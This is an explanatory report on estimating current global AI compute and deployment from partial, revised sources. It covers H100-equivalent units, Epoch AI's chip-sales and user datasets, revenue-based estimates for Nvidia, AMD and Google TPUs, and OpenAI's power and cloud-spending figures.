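# Measuring frontier AI compute and deployment early from voluntary, partial and later-revised reporting

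## What is measured, who reports it and when

AI compute is the computing capacity developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, including Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Nobody publishes complete, current figures for the number of these chips or for how much people and firms use the models that run on them. Researchers estimate both from company accounts, occasional statements, leaks, satellite images and surveys, most of which are late and incomplete.

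In early December 2026, several estimates of the world's total AI compute are available, but they all describe earlier dates. In January Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. The Stanford AI Index 2026, as summarised in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, gave 17.1 million for early 2026. In May Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. To estimate the December total, a researcher would need to know how many chips of each model had reached customers, how fast each model is, how many chips were running and how many had been scrapped, and different companies hold each of those facts.

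A nowcast is an estimate of the present or the very recent past, made before complete data exist. A figure for 1 December 2026 calculated that week is a nowcast, while a figure for the end of 2027 is a forecast because it includes chips that nobody has made yet. The evidence needed to check a nowcast already exists in order books and data centers, and some of it will become public later.

Forecasters need nowcasts because every projection starts from one, and any error in the starting figure carries over proportionally to every later year. For example, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents "today" to 100 million by the end of 2027, over about three years. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock had tripled during 2025 to about 20 million, which implies a little under 7 million at the end of 2024. The two counts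 may not cover the same chips or start on the same day, so comparing them is not a clean test of the forecast's starting figure.

### Quantities that are easy to confuse

A chip changes hands several times before it is used. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by others, earns its revenue when it makes them. Nvidia earns its revenue when it sells them, sometimes to a server builder, before any cloud company takes delivery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind most of the totals above, aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are online. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, put its installation delay at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by the end of that year. The May range came from assuming different delays. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating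 at the end of 2025, and if it takes two, about 12 million were.

Compute figures also depend on whether they count the chips a company owns or the chips it uses. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval (a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten) of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google owned roughly 5 million, but its laboratory Google DeepMind used only about 1.58 million (90% interval 1.0 to 2.5 million), because Google also rents chips to outside customers and runs other products on them. Epoch AI lists the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as owner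 and Anthropic as user, so adding owners' figures to users' figures would count its chips twice.

Capacity at a date is a stock, and the chips sold during a quarter add to it. Nvidia sold 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for five chip designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The five together therefore added about 4.5 million that quarter. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The stock can grow at a different rate, and it tripled in 2025.

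These distinctions matter to a rough estimate for December. If the quarterly addition of 4.5 million keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, or about 26% a quarter, cumulative sales rise from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to a little under 50 million by early December 2026. About 39 million of those are operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 30 million if it takes two. The estimate therefore ranges from 30 to 50 million depending on what "exists" means, before allowing for any error in the underlying figures. The growth trend may also not hold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include an estimate that shipments of Google's TPUs by their supplier, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. This calculation also counts every chip sold as still in service.

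A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, whereas computing capacity is a rate, measured in operations per second. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Governments have used training compute to decide which models to regulate. Longterm Wiki gives the two best-known thresholds: 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and 10²⁶ in US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so a regulator with such a threshold wants to know early how many models will cross it.

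Deployment covers how many people use AI, what share of firms use it, how much revenue it brings in, and how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it processes. None of these measures compute, and they can grow at very different rates from it. Anthropic's run rate (revenue over a short period scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, whereas the world's stock of compute took all of 2025 to triple. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

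### Units, coverage and versions

An H100-equivalent (H100e) has an exact definition:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Converting chip counts to H100e can change which product ranks higher. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates sales of 139,117 H20 chips, a slower product that Nvidia designed for China, and 34,445 of AMD's MI300X. The H20s come to 20,807 H100e and the MI300Xs to 45,514, so about four times as many H20s provided less than half the compute. The unit is based on chips' nominal specifications, and other measures can give quite different growth rates. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found such a difference for agentic workloads.

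Newspapers often drop the word "equivalent" from "H100 equivalents". Business Today gave the Stanford figure as "17.1 million GPUs" in one sentence and correctly in a later one. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cited Epoch AI for a count of "about 20 million AI chips" in the world "today". That number matches Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, so it probably wasn't a count of actual chips or a figure for August.

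Power figures also vary with what they include. IT power is the peak electrical draw of the computing equipment alone. It excludes cooling and other building loads, so a data centre's total power is higher. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns it 1,500 watts of IT power in a worked example, because the server and network around it also draw current. The Stanford report gave two figures for the world's AI chips in late 2025: 11.8 gigawatts for the chips themselves and 29.6 gigawatts for the data centres that house them.

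Coverage is the share of the true total that a dataset captures, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what that total counts. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold an estimated 44% of global AI compute capacity, but they would be a tiny share of all the buildings that contain AI chips. Similarly, the sales dataset tracks only five of many chip designers, but those five account for the large majority of capacity.

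A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a given date. The version that Epoch AI generated on 28 January 2026 lists 681,252 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips sold in the last quarter of 2024. If a later version gave 700,000 for that quarter, the difference of 18,748 would be a revision, whereas a higher figure for the following quarter would be growth. Revisions and growth are easy to confuse when only headline totals are available. Epoch AI's total rose from "more than 15 million" in January to about 20 million in May, but the May article puts sales up to September 2025 at about 16 million. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from adding the last quarter of 2025, rather than from sales made between January and May.

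### Where the figures come from

Listed companies must publish accounts, usually every quarter, and these are the firmest evidence available. TSMC reports quickly. *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) covered its April to June results on 16 July. Nvidia's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, and at the end of October 2026 the latest one that Epoch AI could use had ended in July. The totals in these accounts are trustworthy because executives face legal penalties for false ones. But they are in dollars, and companies have considerable freedom in how they group their products. Companies also have a reason to keep the mix of chips vague, since competitors read their accounts.

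Voluntary statements can be far more direct. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had an electrical capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. No other leading developer has published such a series. Nvidia has at times given total shipments for its Hopper and Blackwell generations of chips. Companies make these statements on no fixed timetable, choose their own definitions and can stop at any time. They also tend to disclose figures that make them look good, which biases any estimate that relies on their disclosures.

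Leaks and press reports supply some of the figures that companies don't publish, occasionally within weeks. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and reporters learned that OpenAI had spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had an interest in how large it looked, and leakers choose which documents to release. Court testimony is another source. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A witness under oath has strong reasons to be accurate, but the lawyers decide which topics he is asked about.

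Market research firms such as IDC sell estimates built from supplier contacts and company data. These estimates include detail that company accounts lack, but they are often slow to appear. The firms rely on subscribers for income, so they have little reason to disclose their methods. IDC put worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025 at $86 billion, and IT-Online's *AI infrastructure spending is breaking records* (2026) reported the figure in February 2026, more than four months after the quarter ended. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, from October 2026, gives IDC's count of 2.008 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year, 678,000 of them Nvidia's. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products these were, so outsiders cannot reliably convert them into H100e.

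Outsiders can observe data centers without the company's cooperation. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite and estimates that their capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. Observers can see a building long before it appears in the owner's accounts, but they can't see the chips inside, and they cover the biggest sites first.

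Statistical offices such as the US Census Bureau gather evidence on deployment by asking samples of firms whether they use AI. They have no product to promote and they publish their sampling methods, so their figures are a useful check on company announcements. Short, frequent surveys can report within weeks, while annual ones take much longer. The answers are the main weakness, because the person who fills in the form may not know what colleagues use, and a "yes" can mean anything from one trial subscription to an automated department.

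### Epoch AI and its datasets

Much of the public evidence on AI compute passes through one organisation. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, which releases its data free of charge and also takes on commissioned research. The datasets that matter most for early measurement are these:

- AI Chip Sales estimates quarterly sales of AI chips by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest.
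- AI Chip Owners divides those chips among the companies that hold them. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.
- AI Chip Users estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use.
- AI Data Centers follows individual sites, and GPU Clusters lists more than 500 large installations.
- AI Models records over 3,200 systems since 1950, with training compute where someone has disclosed or estimated it.
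- AI Companies collects revenue, funding, staffing and compute, and Polling on AI Usage holds survey results on who uses AI.

For the chip datasets, Epoch AI usually reports a median and a 90% interval, which it gets by running a model many times with different plausible inputs. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that the interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results. In the sales data, the top of most intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which are based on reported revenue, and least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium. In the January 2026 version, the Trainium rows for 2024 have no interval, and a note on the Huawei rows warns against taking the intervals too literally.

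Because so many people use this data, agreement between published totals can be weaker evidence than it seems. The Stanford figure of 17.1 million came with a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year and an Nvidia share of over 60%, and Epoch AI gives the same growth rate and share with its own sales table. The Stanford total is therefore very likely an Epoch AI estimate from another date, so it cannot serve as an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates.

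## Estimating compute from chipmakers' revenue

Chip companies publish how much they earn but seldom how many chips they sell. Epoch AI therefore divides revenue by an estimated average price to get a number of chips, then converts that number to H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the calculation for each chip designer. Nvidia reports its AI chip revenue nearly separately from its other revenue, so the estimate for Nvidia needs the fewest assumptions. AMD combines revenue from AI chips and other products in its accounts, and Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys or what it pays for them.

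### Nvidia's revenue model

For each quarter, Epoch AI makes the following calculation for every Nvidia chip model and adds up the results:

H100e = R × h × s ÷ p × k

- R is the compute revenue that Nvidia reports for the quarter.
- h is the share of that revenue that comes from hardware.
- s is the share of hardware revenue that comes from this chip model.
- p is the model's average price.
- k is the number of H100e in one chip.

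R comes from Nvidia's accounts and k from chip specifications. Epoch AI has to estimate h, s and p.

Nvidia divides its Data Center revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI leaves out networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025.

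Nvidia's financial quarters end about a month after calendar quarters begin, so Epoch AI uses interpolation to spread the chips across calendar quarters. This leaves the newest calendar quarter incomplete. Epoch AI's January 2026 data lists only about 722,000 H100e of Nvidia chips for the last quarter of 2025, because Nvidia's latest available accounts only ran to 26 October. The later figure for the full quarter was 2.96 million H100e. The January table labels these rows as incomplete, but someone who missed the label would think Nvidia's sales had fallen by 70% in three months.

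Epoch AI next removes revenue that doesn't come from hardware. Nvidia includes software and its cloud rental service in compute revenue. Together they brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99%. Server parts are harder to account for, because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. In one cost breakdown, the price of an eight-chip H100 server is 38% above the price of the chips alone. However, companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. Nvidia's own H100 servers brought in about 20% of its data center revenue, according to a 2023 article, so the parts other than chips would make up under 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI doesn't subtract these parts, but makes its price ranges wide enough to allow for them.

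Epoch AI then splits the hardware revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when presenting results. In the quarter to January 2025, they reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200). That was about a third of data center revenue. One quarter later, Blackwell's share of compute revenue was "nearly 70%". The mix can change again within months. By January 2026, a newer Blackwell chip, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Where Nvidia gives no breakdown, Epoch AI groups similar chips together, such as the H200 with the H100. It also assumes no sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center chip, which attributes the L40's revenue to other chips.

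Prices are the least certain input, because Nvidia publishes no price list and large customers negotiate. The best evidence for Hopper prices is Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China. That averages $25,000 per chip, although both figures look rounded. Epoch AI uses a range of $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

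The evidence on Blackwell prices is more mixed. Huang said in March 2024 that a single B200, the first main Blackwell chip, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimated that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 if Nvidia keeps 75 to 80% of the price as gross margin. But Nvidia mostly delivers Blackwells in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, puts the price of a rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, whereas HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Rack prices also include networking equipment, which Nvidia counts separately, so compute revenue per chip is lower than the rack price divided by 72.

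Epoch AI concludes that the rack prices imply $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, but widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, it adds 10 to 20%, mostly because of the extra memory, and estimates $38,000 to $49,000.

### A worked quarter

Suppose that Nvidia reports $40 billion of compute revenue, that 97% of it comes from hardware, and that Blackwell makes up 70% of the hardware revenue at $37,000 a chip:

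- Hardware revenue is $40 billion × 0.97 = $38.8 billion.
- Blackwell revenue is $38.8 billion × 0.70 = $27.16 billion.
- The number of Blackwell chips is $27.16 billion ÷ $37,000 = about 734,000.
- At 2.53 H100e per chip, they provide about 1.86 million H100e.

If the other 30% of hardware revenue comes from H100s at $25,600 each, Nvidia also sold about 455,000 of those. That brings the quarter's total to 1.19 million chips, or 2.31 million H100e. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the estimate.

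| Assumption changed | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 2.31 |
| Hardware is 95% of compute revenue | 1.16 | 2.26 |
| Blackwell costs $33,000 | 1.28 | 2.54 |
| Blackwell costs $42,000 | 1.10 | 2.09 |
| Every Blackwell is a B300 at $43,000 | 1.09 | 2.05 |
| Blackwell 60%, H100 40% | 1.24 | 2.20 |
| Blackwell 60%, H100 30%, H20 10% | 1.42 | 2.10 |

The share of revenue from software and cloud hardly affects the estimate. Moving the Blackwell price to either end of Epoch AI's range changes total compute by about 10%. A B300 and a B200 count as the same number of H100 equivalents, but the B300 is more expensive, so the same revenue implies fewer chips and less compute.

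A mistake in the product mix can raise the estimated number of chips while lowering the estimated compute, or the reverse. At these prices, $1 million buys about 68 H100e of compute as B200s, 39 as H100s, or 13 as the slower H20s. If a tenth of the revenue moves from Blackwell to H20s at $11,400 each, the chip count rises by 20% and compute falls by 9%, so an accurate chip count is not enough to check a compute estimate.

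Epoch AI gets its median and 90% interval from a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs this calculation many times with different plausible inputs. It draws prices from a log-normal distribution, so a price is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it.

For the first quarter of 2025, the simulation gave 520,940 B200s, with a 90% interval of 444,056 to 608,605. The upper bound is about 1.4 times the lower bound, which is narrow compared with the intervals for other companies' chips. But the interval covers only the uncertainty Epoch AI built into the model. For example, it doesn't allow for substantial L40 sales, because the model fixes those at zero. Errors also don't necessarily cancel out across quarters. If the assumed Blackwell price is too high in every quarter, the cumulative total is too low by about the same percentage.

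Epoch AI has also adjusted its price assumptions to fit one of Nvidia's disclosures. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the mistake appeared to push its estimate of Hopper sales above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back to almost what it had been. The close match between its Hopper total and Nvidia's is therefore weaker evidence for the method than if Epoch AI had set its prices without seeing Nvidia's number.

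### Dies and packages

In late 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (graphics processors) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October, excluding China. For Blackwell, he was counting dies (single pieces of silicon) rather than packages (the finished components that go into servers). Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages, fewer than the number of Hoppers.

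The mistake doubles the estimate because the 2.53 H100e figure applies to a whole Blackwell package. Multiplying it by 6 million gives 15.2 million H100e, about as much as Epoch AI's January 2026 total for the world. The correct calculation gives 7.6 million.

Revenue is a quick check for this error. Six million packages at $37,000 each would have cost $222 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, and its compute revenue from all chips over the next nine months was $111 billion. Nvidia can't have earned much more than $122 billion from Blackwell by October, and the true figure was lower because it was still selling Hoppers. Three million packages at $37,000 each would have cost $111 billion, which is possible, if a little high.

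Prices can cause the same confusion. HSBC's analysts estimated that a GB200 "superchip" costs $60,000 to $70,000, but a superchip combines two Blackwell packages with one ordinary processor. The price per package is about half that, so a researcher who divided revenue by the full price would count only about half the packages sold.

### Companies that don't report AI chip revenue

AMD reports revenue for its data center division, which sells both its Instinct AI chips and ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Instinct's share of that revenue from a few company statements. AMD said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that its main Instinct line, the MI300, passed $1 billion in the second quarter. The paper therefore assumes that Instinct's share rose from about 30% at the start of the year to 47% at the end, which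 gives a total of $5 billion.

AMD provided less information for 2025, when US export controls stopped sales of its chip for China and demand for another new model was weak. For the second quarter, You and colleagues estimated the Instinct share at 25 to 40%, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. The top of that range is more than 60% above the bottom, even before accounting for uncertainty about prices. The January 2026 data give an interval of about 16,000 to 44,000 for AMD's MI325X chips that quarter.

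Google's TPUs need a longer chain of assumptions. Google designs the chips and buys them from Broadcom, which handles their physical design and orders them from TSMC. Google doesn't publish what it pays, but Broadcom publishes its revenue from AI chips. That revenue includes networking chips as well as custom AI processors, which Broadcom makes for Google and several other customers. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending for 2024 as follows:

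- Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion.
- Broadcom's executives said that custom processors made up roughly 65 to 70% of it, or about $8 to $8.5 billion.
- Meta, the other main customer for custom processors, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom.
- Subtracting Meta's spending leaves roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch AI estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. It multiplied Broadcom's AI chip revenue (close to $20 billion) by the share from custom processors (about 65%) and Google's share of those processors (around 90%). As a rough check, Epoch AI also assumed that Google's TPU spending grew as fast as its total capital spending, which rose by about 75% in 2025. This gives $12 to $13 billion. The check is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings and Nvidia chips.

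Epoch AI then needs a price for each TPU. It estimates the production cost by adding up the main processor die, the memory, the advanced packaging that joins them, and other parts and assembly. For the TPUv7 this comes to $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom adds its gross margin, which is the share of the sale price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI assumes a margin of 50 to 65%, with about 60% as its central figure. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. Google would therefore get 100,000 chips for each $1 billion it spends at a 50% margin, and 70,000 at 65%.

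The evidence on the margin comes mainly from Broadcom's executives and from analysts. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50%. But Tan has a reason to make the business look profitable, and UBS is working from outside the company. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price also differ. Epoch AI's median is $12,000, close to two other reports, but one research firm estimated $8,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

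Finally, Epoch AI has to estimate which TPU models Google bought in each quarter. Google says little about this, so Epoch AI relies on launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts. It assumes that production of one model usually ends soon after production of its successor starts, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. The assumed dates greatly affect the compute estimate because a TPUv6e provides more than four times the compute of a TPUv5e. In January 2026, revised assumptions about model mix and margins raised estimated TPU compute by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%.

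These uncertainties produce wide intervals for new chip models. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's January data gives an estimate of 51,254 TPUv7s, with a 90% interval of 23,949 to 78,369, so the upper bound is more than three times the lower.

*Our latest work*, Epoch AI's most recent TPU estimate, puts Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. Shipped compute doubled from the previous quarter because Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips and the mix shifted to more powerful models. Epoch AI published the estimate on 4 November, when Broadcom's latest results covered the three months to 2 August. If the estimate refers to the calendar quarter, about two of the three months depended on forecasts or other indirect evidence.

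Broadcom's results allow a rough check of Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 TPUs. Its AI chip revenue for the three months to 2 August was $16.7 billion, of which custom processors made up 73%, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). That is about $12.2 billion, nearly as much as in the whole of 2025. HSBC had estimated that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-processor revenue in 2026. At that share and a price of $12,000 per TPU, Google's spending would buy about 790,000 TPUs. The two figures are very close, but this is partly luck, because the share is an annual forecast and the price is for only one model.

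Google's share is also becoming a poorer guide to the number of TPUs. Broadcom now supplies TPUs to Anthropic too, and Tan expects Anthropic to be Broadcom's largest custom-processor customer in 2027. A calculation based only on Google's spending would miss those chips. Counting all of Broadcom's custom processors as TPUs would give too high a number, because Broadcom has started shipping a different chip, Jalapeno, to OpenAI. CRN reports that growing sales of custom processors have reduced Broadcom's overall gross margin. If the margin on TPUs has fallen and Epoch AI hasn't changed its assumed margin, its estimated TPU price is too high and its count too low.

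Epoch AI can't use revenue for every company. Amazon mostly keeps its Trainium chips and rents out access to them, so Epoch AI relies on Amazon's statement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2s. That figure replaced a much higher estimate based on data centers. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. It has also added Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer whose annual report gives the number of units produced and sold.

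### The world total and its growth

The latest world total is Epoch AI's May 2026 figure of about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. It also saw signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell.

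In January, Epoch AI had estimated faster growth, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales and calculated the growth rate from the slope. The period included the surge of 2023, which raised the average. The interval is based on how far the quarterly points lie from the line and does not include the uncertainty in each quarter's sales.

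Missing data may have raised the January rate too. Figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their appearance in the dataset looks like growth. Epoch AI expected little effect because it put these companies at less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its January table, however, they account for about 25% of the H100e sold that quarter. Part of this comes from Trainium2 figures that Epoch AI later cut, but the share is still about 18% without any Trainium2s. The 2.5-fold rate avoids this problem because it starts in 2024, so it is the better basis for projecting from the present.

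The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, although Epoch AI estimates that the compute installed that year was only 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. This means that about 13 million H100e were added in 2025, compared with about 5 million in 2024. If annual additions now grow 2.5-fold each year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, and its growth will then gradually approach 2.5-fold. A forecaster who looked only at the fall in stock growth from 3-fold to 2.7-fold would overestimate the slowdown in chip production, because growth in annual additions would fall only from 2.7-fold to 2.5-fold.

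None of these totals subtract chips that have failed or gone out of use. Epoch AI considers the effect negligible because the stock is growing quickly. It puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, and most of the compute in the total is less than two years old. The omission would matter more if sales stopped growing.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

H100e measure only peak arithmetic speed, not memory capacity, memory speed or the connections between chips. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate and work best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Running a trained model, known as inference, is often limited by memory speed instead. The hardware has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each new token, which may leave the arithmetic units idle.

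H100e does not account for differences in memory between Nvidia's chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200, and both count as 2.53. Customers pay roughly 10 to 20% more for the B300, so the upgrade is presumably worth something to them. Measured in H100e, though, switching from B200s to B300s looks like a fall in compute per dollar.

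In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li used it to measure capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps. Epoch AI reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The average H100e could therefore do about 77% more agentic work at the end of the year than at the start.

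This is a large difference for anyone who uses compute to predict deployment. If agents handled a fixed number of tasks per H100e, 2.6-fold growth in compute would allow 2.6 times as many tasks. According to the index, the hardware could handle 4.6 times as many. Better software or smaller models could increase that further without changing the number of H100e.

The index could grow at a different rate for a different workload. Anyone can calculate H100e from a published specification, and they remain a reasonable unit for estimating how large a training run the world's chips could support. But the November result suggests that H100e greatly understate recent growth in the number of agents that companies could run.

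## Estimating compute from power, cloud spending and satellite images

Researchers can use chipmakers' revenue to estimate how much compute companies have bought, but not who uses it. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many each customer gets. To estimate what a developer uses, researchers start from the power its data centres can draw, its cloud bill, or the buildings where its chips run.

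### OpenAI's power figures

OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published its own capacity figures. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by its chief financial officer, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025, but doesn't specify which day of the year the figures describe or whether they refer to IT power. A chart from OpenAI that Epoch AI reproduced in May labels them as year-end capacity and marks the 2025 figure as an estimate.

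Epoch AI converts the 1.9 gigawatts, or 1,900 megawatts (MW), into H100e as follows:

1. It allows for rounding of up to 50 MW in either direction.
2. It gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and a 10% chance that it meant the power of the whole facility. In the second case, it divides by 1.1 to 1.7 to get IT power.
3. It multiplies by 0.9 to 1.2 in case OpenAI's own total is wrong. The median IT power is then 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.
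4. It estimates which chips OpenAI added each year. OpenAI mostly used Nvidia chips and rented them on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales outside China half a quarter to two quarters earlier.
5. It divides the power for each chip model by the watts that one installed chip needs, then converts the chips to H100e.

The result is Epoch AI's median of 1.74 million H100e.

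The compute that a given amount of power supports depends on the chip mix, because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100's share of its server's power is 1,275 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by about 1.14 to account for other IT equipment, so each H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e), so a megawatt of Blackwells provides about 1,210 H100e. For OpenAI, 1,950 MW would have supported about 1.3 million H100e if it had used only H100s, or about 2.4 million if it had used only Blackwells.

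The deployment lag affects the estimate by changing the mix of chips. Nvidia began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means that OpenAI added more Hoppers and fewer Blackwells during 2025. Early that year, many companies reportedly had to delay GB200 installations by months because the racks overheated. If OpenAI's suppliers had unusually long delays, the true figure is probably below Epoch AI's median.

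OpenAI's compute also grew faster than its power. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is about 700 H100e for each megawatt added in 2024 and 1,040 for each megawatt added in 2025. Scaling the 2024 estimate in line with power would give only 1.2 million for 2025, about 30% below Epoch AI's estimate.

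Rounding is a minor problem for the 2025 figure but a serious one for growth rates. An error of 0.05 gigawatts is less than 3% of the 1.9 gigawatts reported for 2025, but it is 25% of the 0.2 gigawatts reported for 2023. Friar wrote that compute had grown 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, but growth calculated from the unrounded figures could be between about 7-fold and 13-fold.

Whether OpenAI meant IT power is a larger uncertainty for 2025. Epoch AI thinks it did, partly because technology companies usually quote IT power and partly because the other reading gives a "surprisingly low" total of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason is weak without other evidence of how much compute OpenAI had, but OpenAI's cloud bill provides some.

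### OpenAI's cloud spending

Press reports put OpenAI's spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals in a second model:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

Estimating OpenAI's capacity at the end of a year requires its spending rate on that date, because the company was spending much more in December than in January. If its spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it reached about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. With 8,760 hours in a year, Epoch AI's median capacity estimates would then imply prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour.

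| Estimate of OpenAI's compute (H100e) | Power model | Cloud-spending model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 | 506,000 |
| 90% interval | 276,000 to 485,000 | 297,000 to 773,000 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |
| 90% interval | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.14 to 2.41 million |
| Growth during 2025 | 4.5-fold | 3.2-fold |

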